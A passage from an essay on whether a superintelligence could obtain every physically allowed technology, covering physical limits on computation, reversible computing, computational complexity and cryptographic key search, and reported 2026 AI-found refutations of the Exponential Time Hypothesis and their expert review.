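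Complete control also makes permanent protection impossible, because outsiders can alter any region. Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton no finite set-up can put a region into a chosen state and guarantee that it stays there for ever. Janzing and Wocjan (2017), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, add that in Schaeffer's automaton the number of surrounding cells one must prepare grows in proportion to the number of operations. Schaeffer's machinery also flies apart after a single use, so it isn't a constructor in Deutsch's sense.

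No universe could permit every technology we can consistently describe. For example, we can describe a wall that nothing can breach and a tool that can breach every wall, but no laws of physics could allow both.

### What counts as one technology?

The object that nobody can make in the Game of Life contains one exact arrangement of cells, but anyone who just wanted something stable could easily make a different object. Similarly, many drugs, vaccines or operations might count as "a cure for this disease", but only one thing counts as "this exact molecule".

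Suppose there are 500 independent ways to treat a disease, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being achievable. The chance that at least one is achievable is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent, even though any particular one probably isn't. This result depends on the treatments being independent. If all 500 require getting a drug into the brain, and nothing can get it there, they will all fail.

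Deutsch's definition of a task helps show which descriptions make a technology easier to obtain. Adding another permitted output can't make a task harder, because any machine that met the old specification also meets the new one. Adding inputs can't make a task easier. For example, a treatment for all tumours has to work on one patient's tumour and on every other tumour as well. "A cure for cancer" therefore puts few limits on the method but requires it to work in a very wide range of cases.

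Deutsch also leaves names and locations out of his tasks. Turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is not a task in his sense, but doing this to any structure with the same specification is. By this rule, a superintelligence that never visited a particular galaxy beyond the cosmic horizon would not be missing a technology.

The strong claim can look hopeless if we count each molecule as a separate technology. Chemists often estimate that about 10⁶⁰ molecules of roughly drug size are possible, and the solar system contains only about 10⁵⁷ atoms. A superintelligence that used all of those atoms still couldn't have one of each molecule at the same time. But if it had a machine that could make any such molecule on request, we might say it had the technology for all of them. Bostrom avoids this problem by restricting his conjecture to basic capabilities. Anyone who drops that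 restriction should decide in advance what counts as a technology. Otherwise they can excuse every device that fails by pointing to some broader capability that succeeded.

### What if known physics is wrong?

Our list of technologies that physics allows could leave out some that are possible and include some that aren't. Nineteenth-century chemists had good reason to think that nobody could turn one element into another, but physicists later learned how to do it. Newton's mechanics set no limit on a spacecraft's speed, but relativity does. Even the cosmic horizon would move, or perhaps disappear, if whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion weakened over time.

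Some physical prohibitions are more secure than others. Violaris (2024), in *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics*, points out that principles stated without reference to particular laws of motion can constrain undiscovered theories, such as a theory of quantum gravity. The ban on perpetual motion is one such principle, and it still holds even though Newton's mechanics has been superseded. We should be less confident about a ban that depends on the properties of the particles discovered so far.

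It is harder to be sure that something is allowed. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was allowed long before anyone built an aeroplane, but there is no such natural example for most of the machines people hope a superintelligence will make, and we can check those only against the laws we know. The strong claim has to be about the true laws, since no system can build something that only a mistaken theory permits. So nobody can currently list every technology the claim covers.

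### A more useful meaning

For the strong claim to be both true and informative, "feasible" has to require more than being allowed, but it can't be defined as whatever a superintelligence could obtain. We could start by calling a capability feasible if some procedure could produce it from the present state of the world using no more than a stated amount of computation, experiment, matter, energy and time.

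That is still too broad, because dialling the correct hundred digits would count as a quick way to open the locked safe, even though nobody knows them. Computer scientists face the same problem when they measure how hard a puzzle is, since for any single puzzle there is a program that prints the answer. They avoid this by requiring one method that works on every puzzle of that type.

I. J. Good's and Deutsch's successors could most reasonably defend a definition with a similar requirement. A capability is feasible within a given budget if some general method would produce it from the present state of the world without exceeding that budget, and would also succeed on most problems of the same kind. Opening the safe no longer counts as feasible, because no method opens most safes like it in any realistic amount of time. Making the copper cable isn't feasible on a budget of Earth's copper reserves,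 but it might be on a budget of several planets. Producing a new drug is feasible if some way of searching for drugs stays within the budget and works for most comparable diseases.

The revised claim is that any superintelligence that wants a feasible capability and has the budget for it will obtain it. This isn't true by definition, because a system can outperform large groups of experts at nearly every task without knowing the best method for each. The claim would be false if a superintelligence spent the whole budget and failed, and someone else then succeeded with less by using a general method. But it is plausible, because a general method works on easy problems as well as hard ones, which gives a capable system many chances to discover the method.

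The weakest part of the definition is the phrase "of the same kind". People can define a kind to suit their argument, and some technologies may not closely resemble any others.

The revised claim also doesn't specify how large the budgets can be, or how many physically possible technologies would fit within them. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to have the machine that repairs ageing cells would need to describe a way to develop it and estimate the computation, experiments and materials required.

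## How much computation does physics allow?

Computation is the easiest of these resources to bound. A computer is a physical object, so its energy, size and temperature limit what it can do. Physicists can therefore calculate limits that apply to any design, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Heat, speed, memory and distance

Ordinary computers constantly throw information away. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so when it returns 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible inputs it received. But the known laws of motion are reversible, so the missing information must still exist somewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

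In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer concluded that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. This assumes that the heat goes into surroundings at temperature T and that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It would be about a hundredth of that for a computer that could release its heat into deep space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

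Energy also limits speed. Each step of a computation takes the computer to a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the previous one. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds for each such step, where h is Planck's constant and E is measured from the lowest energy the system can have. It can therefore perform at most 4E/h steps per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

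*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. A changing quantum state combines components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only when the oscillations have drifted far enough out of step to cancel, which takes longer when the average energy is low. An older theorem gives a similar limit based on the spread of the energies. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) showed that the combined limit is tight, so it cannot be lowered.

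Hans Bremermann proposed a similar ceiling in the 1960s. He multiplied a computer's mass by c²/h and got about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure. People still quote Bremermann's limit, but Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that critics accused him of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, a problem the later Margolus–Levitin theorem doesn't have.

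Jacob Bekenstein used the thermodynamics of black holes to derive a limit on how much information a physical system can hold. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole would reach the limit, and ordinary matter falls far short of it.

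The last limit is the speed of light, which matters most for very large minds. Nerve impulses travel at most about 100 metres per second, about three million times slower than light. A computer that signalled with light could therefore be 450 kilometres wide and send a message across itself in the time an impulse takes to cross a human brain. The same trip would take more than 16 minutes in a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit, and about 100,000 years in one as wide as the galaxy. A machine that large could do a vast amount of thinking in total, but its parts would have to work alone most of the time. It would suit tasks that divide into independent pieces, but not tasks in which every step depends on the one before.

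### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all that energy went into computing, the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among more processors wouldn't raise the total, because each one would run proportionally more slowly.

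Lloyd estimated the memory by counting the states the same energy could take if it filled the litre as radiation. This gives about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Each bit could flip roughly 10¹⁹ times a second, or about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine.

Nobody could use such a laptop. All its matter would have to become energy at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Some operations would also go wrong, and correcting an error means getting rid of the information about what it was, which releases energy. Even with one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

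Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would let its parts communicate faster, but it would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to determine whether anyone could program it or read the answer in the radiation it left behind.

A kilogram of ordinary solid matter is a more realistic starting point. It has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and experimenters have already stored single bits on individual nuclei. Lloyd estimates that the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, which gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But heat would stop an ordinary computer long before it reached the quantum speed limit. At room temperature, if every operation erased one bit, the machine would produce at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times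 the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### The universe as a computer

A superintelligence could compute more with more matter, but the total is finite. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. He assumes the standard Big Bang model and applies the Margolus–Levitin limit to all the energy within the horizon. This gives roughly (t/t_P)² operations, where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. If gravity can store information too, the number of bits might be as high as 10¹²⁰. When Lloyd wrote, all the computers ever built had performed only about 2 × 10³¹ operations, by a deliberately generous estimate.

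That estimate concerns the past. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), asked how much a civilisation could compute in the future if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. They imagined machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, copy themselves, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. In their simplest model, only an eighth of the volume inside the cosmic horizon is close enough for the radiation to reach home, and the radiation loses seven-eighths of its energy on the way. The civilisation collects about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

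A civilisation can't make its available energy last for ever by running its computers ever colder, because in an accelerating universe the horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Krauss and Starkman divide the available energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature and get a total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the whole future. Leaving computers where the matter is and sending home only the results would give about a sixth as much, because each computer would eventually lose contact. They add that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, couldn't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation.

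These figures depend on the cosmology. *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* describes universes that have no cosmological constant (the simplest explanation for the accelerating expansion of ours) and that expand slightly faster in some directions than in others. This uneven expansion would create temperature differences that a civilisation could use to process information forever. But observations suggest that our universe isn't one of these.

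### Can a computer avoid Landauer's cost?

Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer loses information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, so in principle it needn't produce any heat. Krauss and Starkman's calculation, however, assumes that the civilisation must use energy for every bit it processes. John von Neumann had made a similar assumption in 1949, when he wrongly said that every elementary step in a computation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

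Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed that a computer could do any calculation without losing information. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the record to its blank state without erasing it. In his simplest method, as Bennett explains in a set of lecture slides, a calculation of T steps takes only 2T steps but needs temporary memory in proportion to T, so a very long calculation needs a very large memory.

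Building such a machine is harder. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett 1982) reviews a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which hard balls carry the bits and compute by bouncing off each other and off fixed walls. With perfect parts, it would run at full speed and produce no heat. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path. Even if the balls were aimed perfectly, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble their motion within a few hundred collisions.

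The other kind of design works despite random motion. Bennett compares it to RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA. Molecular jostling moves the enzyme both backwards and forwards along the DNA, and a supply of chemical energy makes forward steps more likely. In bacteria, it copies about 30 letters a second and uses about 20 kT of energy on each. With a much weaker push forward, it might take 11 steps forward for every 10 back and use only about 0.1 kT per letter of net progress. The energy used per letter approaches zero only as the copying speed approaches zero.

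Copying more slowly also causes more mistakes, because the enzyme has more chances to go wrong on each letter. Bennett describes a copying system that makes one error in every 10,000 steps. If it used 0.1 kT of energy per letter, about one letter in a thousand would be wrong, and with a thousandth of that energy the copy would be almost worthless. Better parts could lower the error rate, but the computer would still have to remove the remaining errors, which takes energy.

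Reversible computing greatly weakens Landauer's limit but doesn't remove it. A slow, accurate machine could perform many operations for each bit it had to erase, so Krauss and Starkman's 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ may be too low as a limit on the number of steps. They acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), that almost heat-free computation was the one remaining hope for a civilisation that wanted to last for ever. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports their reply that sophisticated thought will certainly need to erase information.

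Even without that claim about thought, their conclusion holds in a weaker form. A machine with M bits has only 2ᴹ possible states. If it is isolated and never erases anything, it must eventually return to its starting state and repeat itself, so it can run forever but can't keep producing new results.

### Present chips and the brain

Today's chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note. The note assumes that an operation on two eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits. At Landauer's limit, a joule would then be enough for about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so conventional chips could become about three million times more efficient.

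The brain isn't close to the limit either. Bennett estimates that one nerve impulse uses about 10¹¹ kT, and attributes this to the large size of neurons, since the molecular machinery that copies genes and builds proteins uses only 20 to 100 kT per step. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ joules over 30 years, which gives 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. On that estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as a present chip. But nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to match a brain, and the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

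The gap in raw speed is much wider. Suppose a kilogram of chips uses a kilowatt and each arithmetic operation counts as a thousand of Lloyd's elementary ones. The chips would then perform about 10¹⁹ elementary operations per second. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is 10²¹ times higher than that, and the ultimate laptop is more than 10³¹ times faster than the chips.

### How far could AI go?

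Forethought combines possible hardware and software improvements into one measure, effective compute. Under this measure, halving the computation a program needs is equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times | Learning as efficiently as a human would save a factor of 10⁵. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might save another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. |
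| Chip technology | About 200 times with present methods, or 10⁶ near Landauer's limit | Energy used per operation |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 10⁵ times | AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold, and solar power could increase the total supply 3,000-fold. |
| More chips, powered from space | A further 10⁹ times | Capturing all the energy the Sun gives off |

These gains multiply to about 10²³ with energy captured on Earth and 10³² with the Sun's whole output. The software figure is the largest and the least certain. To get the first part of it, Forethought compares a human lifetime of learning with the computation it expected OpenAI to use to train GPT-6, which didn't yet exist. It assumes that each operation would be as useful in the machine as in the brain, which no law of physics supports. The limits on chips and solar power are much easier to check, though reversible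 computing could raise the limit on chips.

If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase by Forethought's full factor of 10³² in about 32 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that rate at about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. Growth will presumably slow well before the 32 years are up, since spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

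In some models of self-improving AI, computing speed grows even faster. In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop this process after about a hundred doublings, even if each kilogram of hardware could reach the speed of Lloyd's laptop.

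Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to expect it to end much sooner. If each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, such as four years. For the speed to become infinite, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. An AI might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving the way developers train a model takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of making chips could take decades. Ord thinks all these times could fall, though probably not to zero. Growth might then be faster than exponential for a while, settle into a rapid exponential, and finally level off.

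Progress could level off far below the physical limits. Ord suggests that the best possible silicon chip might be far worse than the best possible computer, and that the best possible neural network might make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data may also lack the information needed to learn some skills. Ord says it isn't clear that present methods, even with unlimited computation, would produce a system that did well at tasks where no simple test can tell a good answer from a bad one.

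*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how progress within one approach might stall. Bostrom's balance between ability and difficulty applies here too, and near the limit of an approach, difficulty rises too steeply for self-improvement to sustain itself. A new approach could move the limit and restart the process, so the model doesn't identify a final ceiling.

### When does a finite budget matter?

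Any intelligence that runs on physical hardware is finite, which matters if the list of feasible technologies is endless. But the physical limit on computation is so high that we can infer almost nothing from it about whether a particular medicine or machine is within reach. Designing one could take a million times as much computation as anyone has today and still be far below the limit.

How large a task physics allows depends on how quickly the number of operations grows with the task's size. Suppose a task of size n takes n³ operations. The ultimate laptop could complete one of size 8 × 10¹⁶ in a second, and the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates for the whole history of the observable universe would be enough for a size of 10⁴⁰. If the task takes 2ⁿ operations instead, as some exhaustive searches do, the laptop could reach a size of 168 in a second, and 10¹²⁰ operations would only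 raise that to 398.

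## Can every workable design be found by searching?

Exhaustive search is the most reliable way to find a design. A computer lists every candidate of a given size, tests each one, and stops when something works. This takes no insight, and if the list contains a workable design, the computer will find it. But each additional yes-or-no choice in a design doubles the length of the list, so the list soon becomes too long for any physically possible computer to search. A superintelligence would nearly always need a better method, and some problems may not have one.

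### Checking an answer and finding one

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some fast method solves. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can confirm a "yes" given the right evidence.

A standard example is 3-SAT, which can be described with n on/off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. An example of a rule is "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is off". The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Checking a given setting is quick, but finding one that obeys every rule is harder, because there are 2ⁿ settings and the rules interact.

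Every problem in P is also in NP, because a fast method for solving a problem can also be used to check its answers. Nobody has settled whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists expect them to differ.

3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method can translate any NP problem into it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered NP-complete problems in the early 1970s, and researchers have since found thousands more, in scheduling, packing, routing and circuit layout. A fast method for solving any of them would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. If the resulting methods were also fast in practice, finding a design would be about as easy as checking one. Premise 3 of the strong claim, that enough intelligence will find every design, would then need little further defence for any design that a computer can check.

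If P and NP differ, every NP-complete problem has some hard instances, but they could be so rare that nobody ever meets one. Cryptographers need hard instances that they can produce on demand. They rely on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but which no fast method can reverse for a random input, except with negligible probability. If one-way functions exist, then P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether the converse is true.

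In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours. In one, Heuristica, NP-complete problems have hard instances, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. In another, Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so people can easily create puzzles that nobody else can solve. A superintelligence would find far more designs in Heuristica than in Minicrypt.

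### A key engraved on a metal plate

Suppose someone encrypts a long file with a random 256-bit key, using a standard cipher such as AES, and then destroys the key. An engraver who knew the key's 64 characters could engrave them on a metal plate in a few minutes. Checking the plate would also be easy, because the right key turns the file back into readable text.

If an encrypted file is long enough, only one key will produce readable text, so a mind with unlimited computation could work out the key from the file alone. Someone trying to open a safe with an unrecorded combination lacks the evidence to work it out.

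A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. If a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero erased one bit for each key it tried, Landauer's bound implies that trying them all would take at least about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun would need nearly 3 × 10²⁰ years to give off that much energy, which is about 20 billion times the age of the universe. On average, the computer would find the key after trying half of them.

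Physics does not quite rule that out, because Krauss and Starkman's expanding civilisation would collect about ten trillion times as much energy. But the person encrypting the file could have chosen a 512-bit key with almost no extra computation. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ such keys, and even this civilisation could only ever process about 10¹²⁰ bits.

A reversible computer could test keys without erasing anything, so Landauer's bound wouldn't apply to each test. But it would still have to perform the tests, and reversible computers save energy by running slowly. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the speed Lloyd estimated for ordinary matter, would take about 60,000 years to try every 256-bit key if each test were a single operation, or about six billion years if each test took 100,000 operations.

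A quantum computer would shorten the search much more. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps, so finding a 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸. The steps have to happen one after another, so a single machine running a billion steps per second would need more than 10²¹ years. Sharing the work among M machines makes it only √M times faster, so finishing within a century would take about 7 × 10³⁹ machines. If each weighed a kilogram, they would weigh as much as 3.6 billion Suns.

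Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum computer can do substantially better than Grover's method if all it can do is test keys. A real attacker can also study how the cipher works and look for a weakness, and nobody has proved that AES has no serious weakness. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and two colleagues found a shortcut for its 256-bit version, but it makes the search only about three times faster. Researchers have completely broken other systems. The designers of the encryption scheme SIKE had hoped it would resist even quantum computers, but in 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

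So the plate is out of reach only if a conjecture is true. According to Freedom Bunker's _HOLY SH*T_ (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that he is "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies hold major unpublished results in cryptography. He hadn't seen the details and didn't say which ciphers might be at risk, so this is only a rumour for now.

### Do useful technologies involve searches like this?

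Bostrom's completion conjecture covers only "important basic capabilities", and one engraved plate hardly counts as that. A technology that could read anyone's encrypted messages would be important, since governments badly want that ability, but if good ciphers have no weakness, no such technology is possible and the conjecture doesn't apply to it. Encryption is therefore a problem for the claim that a superintelligence would obtain everything physics allows, but only a slight one for Bostrom's weaker claim.

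To weaken that claim too, a sceptic would have to name an important capability whose workable designs exist but are as hard to find as a cryptographic key. Some real design problems look that hard. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that predicting how a protein folds is NP-complete in a simplified model. In 2002 Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved that choosing the best amino acids for a protein of a given shape is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Francisco Barahona showed in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy state of certain disordered magnets is also NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method solves every instance of these problems exactly.

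The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) that we can learn little from results like these about what AI could achieve. They concern exact answers to the worst instances, and they describe how running time grows with problem size, not how long any particular problem takes. Branwen adds that an AI could use more computing power than people do, and that small advantages on each task can build up into a large one overall.

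Practical experience largely supports this. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing and proved that none was shorter. Chip designers also routinely use software that solves satisfiability problems with millions of true-or-false variables. These problems have a lot of structure that the software can exploit.

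But Branwen is replying to people who think computational complexity will keep AI from being much more capable than humans. He could be right that it won't, even if some physically possible technologies remain out of reach forever.

Approximate answers are often good enough, and few engineers would care if a bridge were 1 per cent heavier than the lightest possible one. But sometimes even approximation is hard. If every rule in a 3-SAT problem mentions three different switches, a random setting obeys seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some setting obeys every rule. Some problems also need an exact answer. An encryption key with only seven-eighths of its bits right won't decrypt a message.

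Evolution has produced sophisticated machinery without solving the hardest version of these problems. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal considered how many shapes a protein could take. If it has 100 links and each can take three positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying every shape. Organisms depend on their proteins folding reliably, so natural selection has favoured sequences that fold easily. Even these can misfold. Prions, which cause fatal brain diseases, are proteins stuck in a harmful shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately in 2020, also worked mostly with sequences that evolution had already selected.

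Usually there are also many designs that would work. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10¹² random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids. They looked for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells, and found four unrelated families. They had tested almost none of the 10¹⁰⁴ or so possible sequences of that length, but they succeeded because roughly one random protein in 10¹¹ could bind ATP.

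An engineer can make a search easier by choosing a design whose parts can be tested separately, or by switching materials. A superintelligence could do the same, and would probably know about more alternatives. Neither can make the search easier this way when only one answer will do, or when an opponent has deliberately chosen a hard problem, as cryptographers do. Nobody chooses the problems in chemistry and engineering for their difficulty.

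I don't know of any important technology shown to require a search as hopeless as the search for a cipher's key. The most likely candidate would be a system behind one of Bostrom's complexity barriers, where a designer would get no more guidance than someone searching for that key.

### Two claims against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI companies claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known conjectures about how hard these searches are. If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no fast method, but it might still have one that takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999 as a stronger limit. Under ETH, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n switches in about 2 to the power εn steps. The best algorithms known before October took about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power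 0.39n. If ETH is true, researchers could lower the 0.39, but not arbitrarily close to zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic announced a refutation by its own model a few hours later. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both models found their proofs on 16 October. Both algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which also shows whether any exist.

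*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same running time for both algorithms, 2 to the power Cn(log log n)/√(log n), where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n and eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Even if C were 1, with natural logarithms, a puzzle would need about 10⁸⁰ switches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, before the fraction fell to the 0.39 that earlier algorithms had reached. If the number of rules is at most a fixed multiple of the number of switches, both algorithms are slightly faster because the log log n factor disappears.

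*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches that fall into two groups of 50, and no rule involves switches from both groups. We could count the settings that satisfy the rules for each group separately and multiply the results, which means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split up like this, so the algorithm changes the rules until they do and then works back to the original puzzle.

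Dias and Lima illustrate this with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. To count them, we give each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, multiply the two scores, and add up the results for all eight settings. We then replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts that can be counted separately. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

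For other values of T, the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line. If we know the line's height and slope at T = 1, we can follow it back to T = 0 and get 5 without counting the original puzzle directly. In a larger puzzle, the line becomes a complicated curve. The algorithm then needs the curve's height, slope and higher rates of change at several values of T, and the rates of change take the most computation. OpenAI proves its best running time by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

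### Have experts confirmed the proofs?

Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker running time than its paper, but one that would still refute the hypothesis. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) notes that Anthropic has a Lean version of its counting theorem. A successful check makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely. But as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the companies say it does.

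Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and Enter.co reports that the company agreed to publish it and fund a conference. The three wrote that their involvement should not count as certification. Williams added that they had not signed a confidentiality agreement and would not be paid, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

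The reviewers had not reached a verdict by 7 November, when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared. Among researchers who have used the results since then, Brunner and colleagues call the hypothesis false, whereas Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes "if the reported bounds hold". I think the hypothesis is probably false, since two companies have published proofs that have passed computer checks.

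### How large must a puzzle be before the algorithms help?

Neither algorithm would speed up any search that people could carry out. Dias and Lima assumed OpenAI's proof was correct and asked when its guaranteed running time would beat trying every setting. The answer depends on a constant, C, which OpenAI's paper doesn't give. If C were 2, a puzzle would need more than 10³² switches before the guarantee beat trying every setting, and if C were 3, it would need more than 10¹²⁵. They then worked out the constants from the proof for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch. For these puzzles, the guarantee is no better than trying every setting until the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

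*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) made similar calculations for the other algorithm but compared it with the best earlier algorithms, which is a harder test. The paper also improved parts of Anthropic's method. The table gives its estimates of the smallest puzzles on which the guaranteed running time would be shorter than that of the earlier algorithms.

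| Type of puzzle | Anthropic's algorithm | With Majdoddin's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per switch | About 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules | About 2⁴²⁰ rules |
| Any 3-SAT puzzle | A number of switches with about 2.2 trillion binary digits | A number of switches with about 8.6 billion binary digits |

Majdoddin's paper is dated 30 October, only four days after the announcements, so further improvements may follow. But his most interesting result is a reason to doubt that they will make the algorithm practical. Anthropic's algorithm turns a puzzle into a network of K tables, in which every pair shares a string of bits. It rewrites the links between the tables as a sum of simpler networks, merges groups of tables, and repeats.

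Majdoddin defines a class of "grid algorithms" that work in this way, including Anthropic's. He argues that such an algorithm must add at least 1/log₂K to the exponent of its running time for each shared bit. To beat earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT, it must reduce that figure to around 1/10,000, so K must have thousands of binary digits. He concludes that no grid algorithm can gain anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, however cleverly people choose its parts.

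This calculation uses only the main term of the running time. It comes from a single-author preprint whose proofs Majdoddin developed with Anthropic's Claude models, so it needs independent checking. It also covers only one class of methods, which excludes OpenAI's algorithm. However, Majdoddin estimates that even with improvements he could justify but not prove, that algorithm would need about 2 to the power 370,000 rules before it helped.

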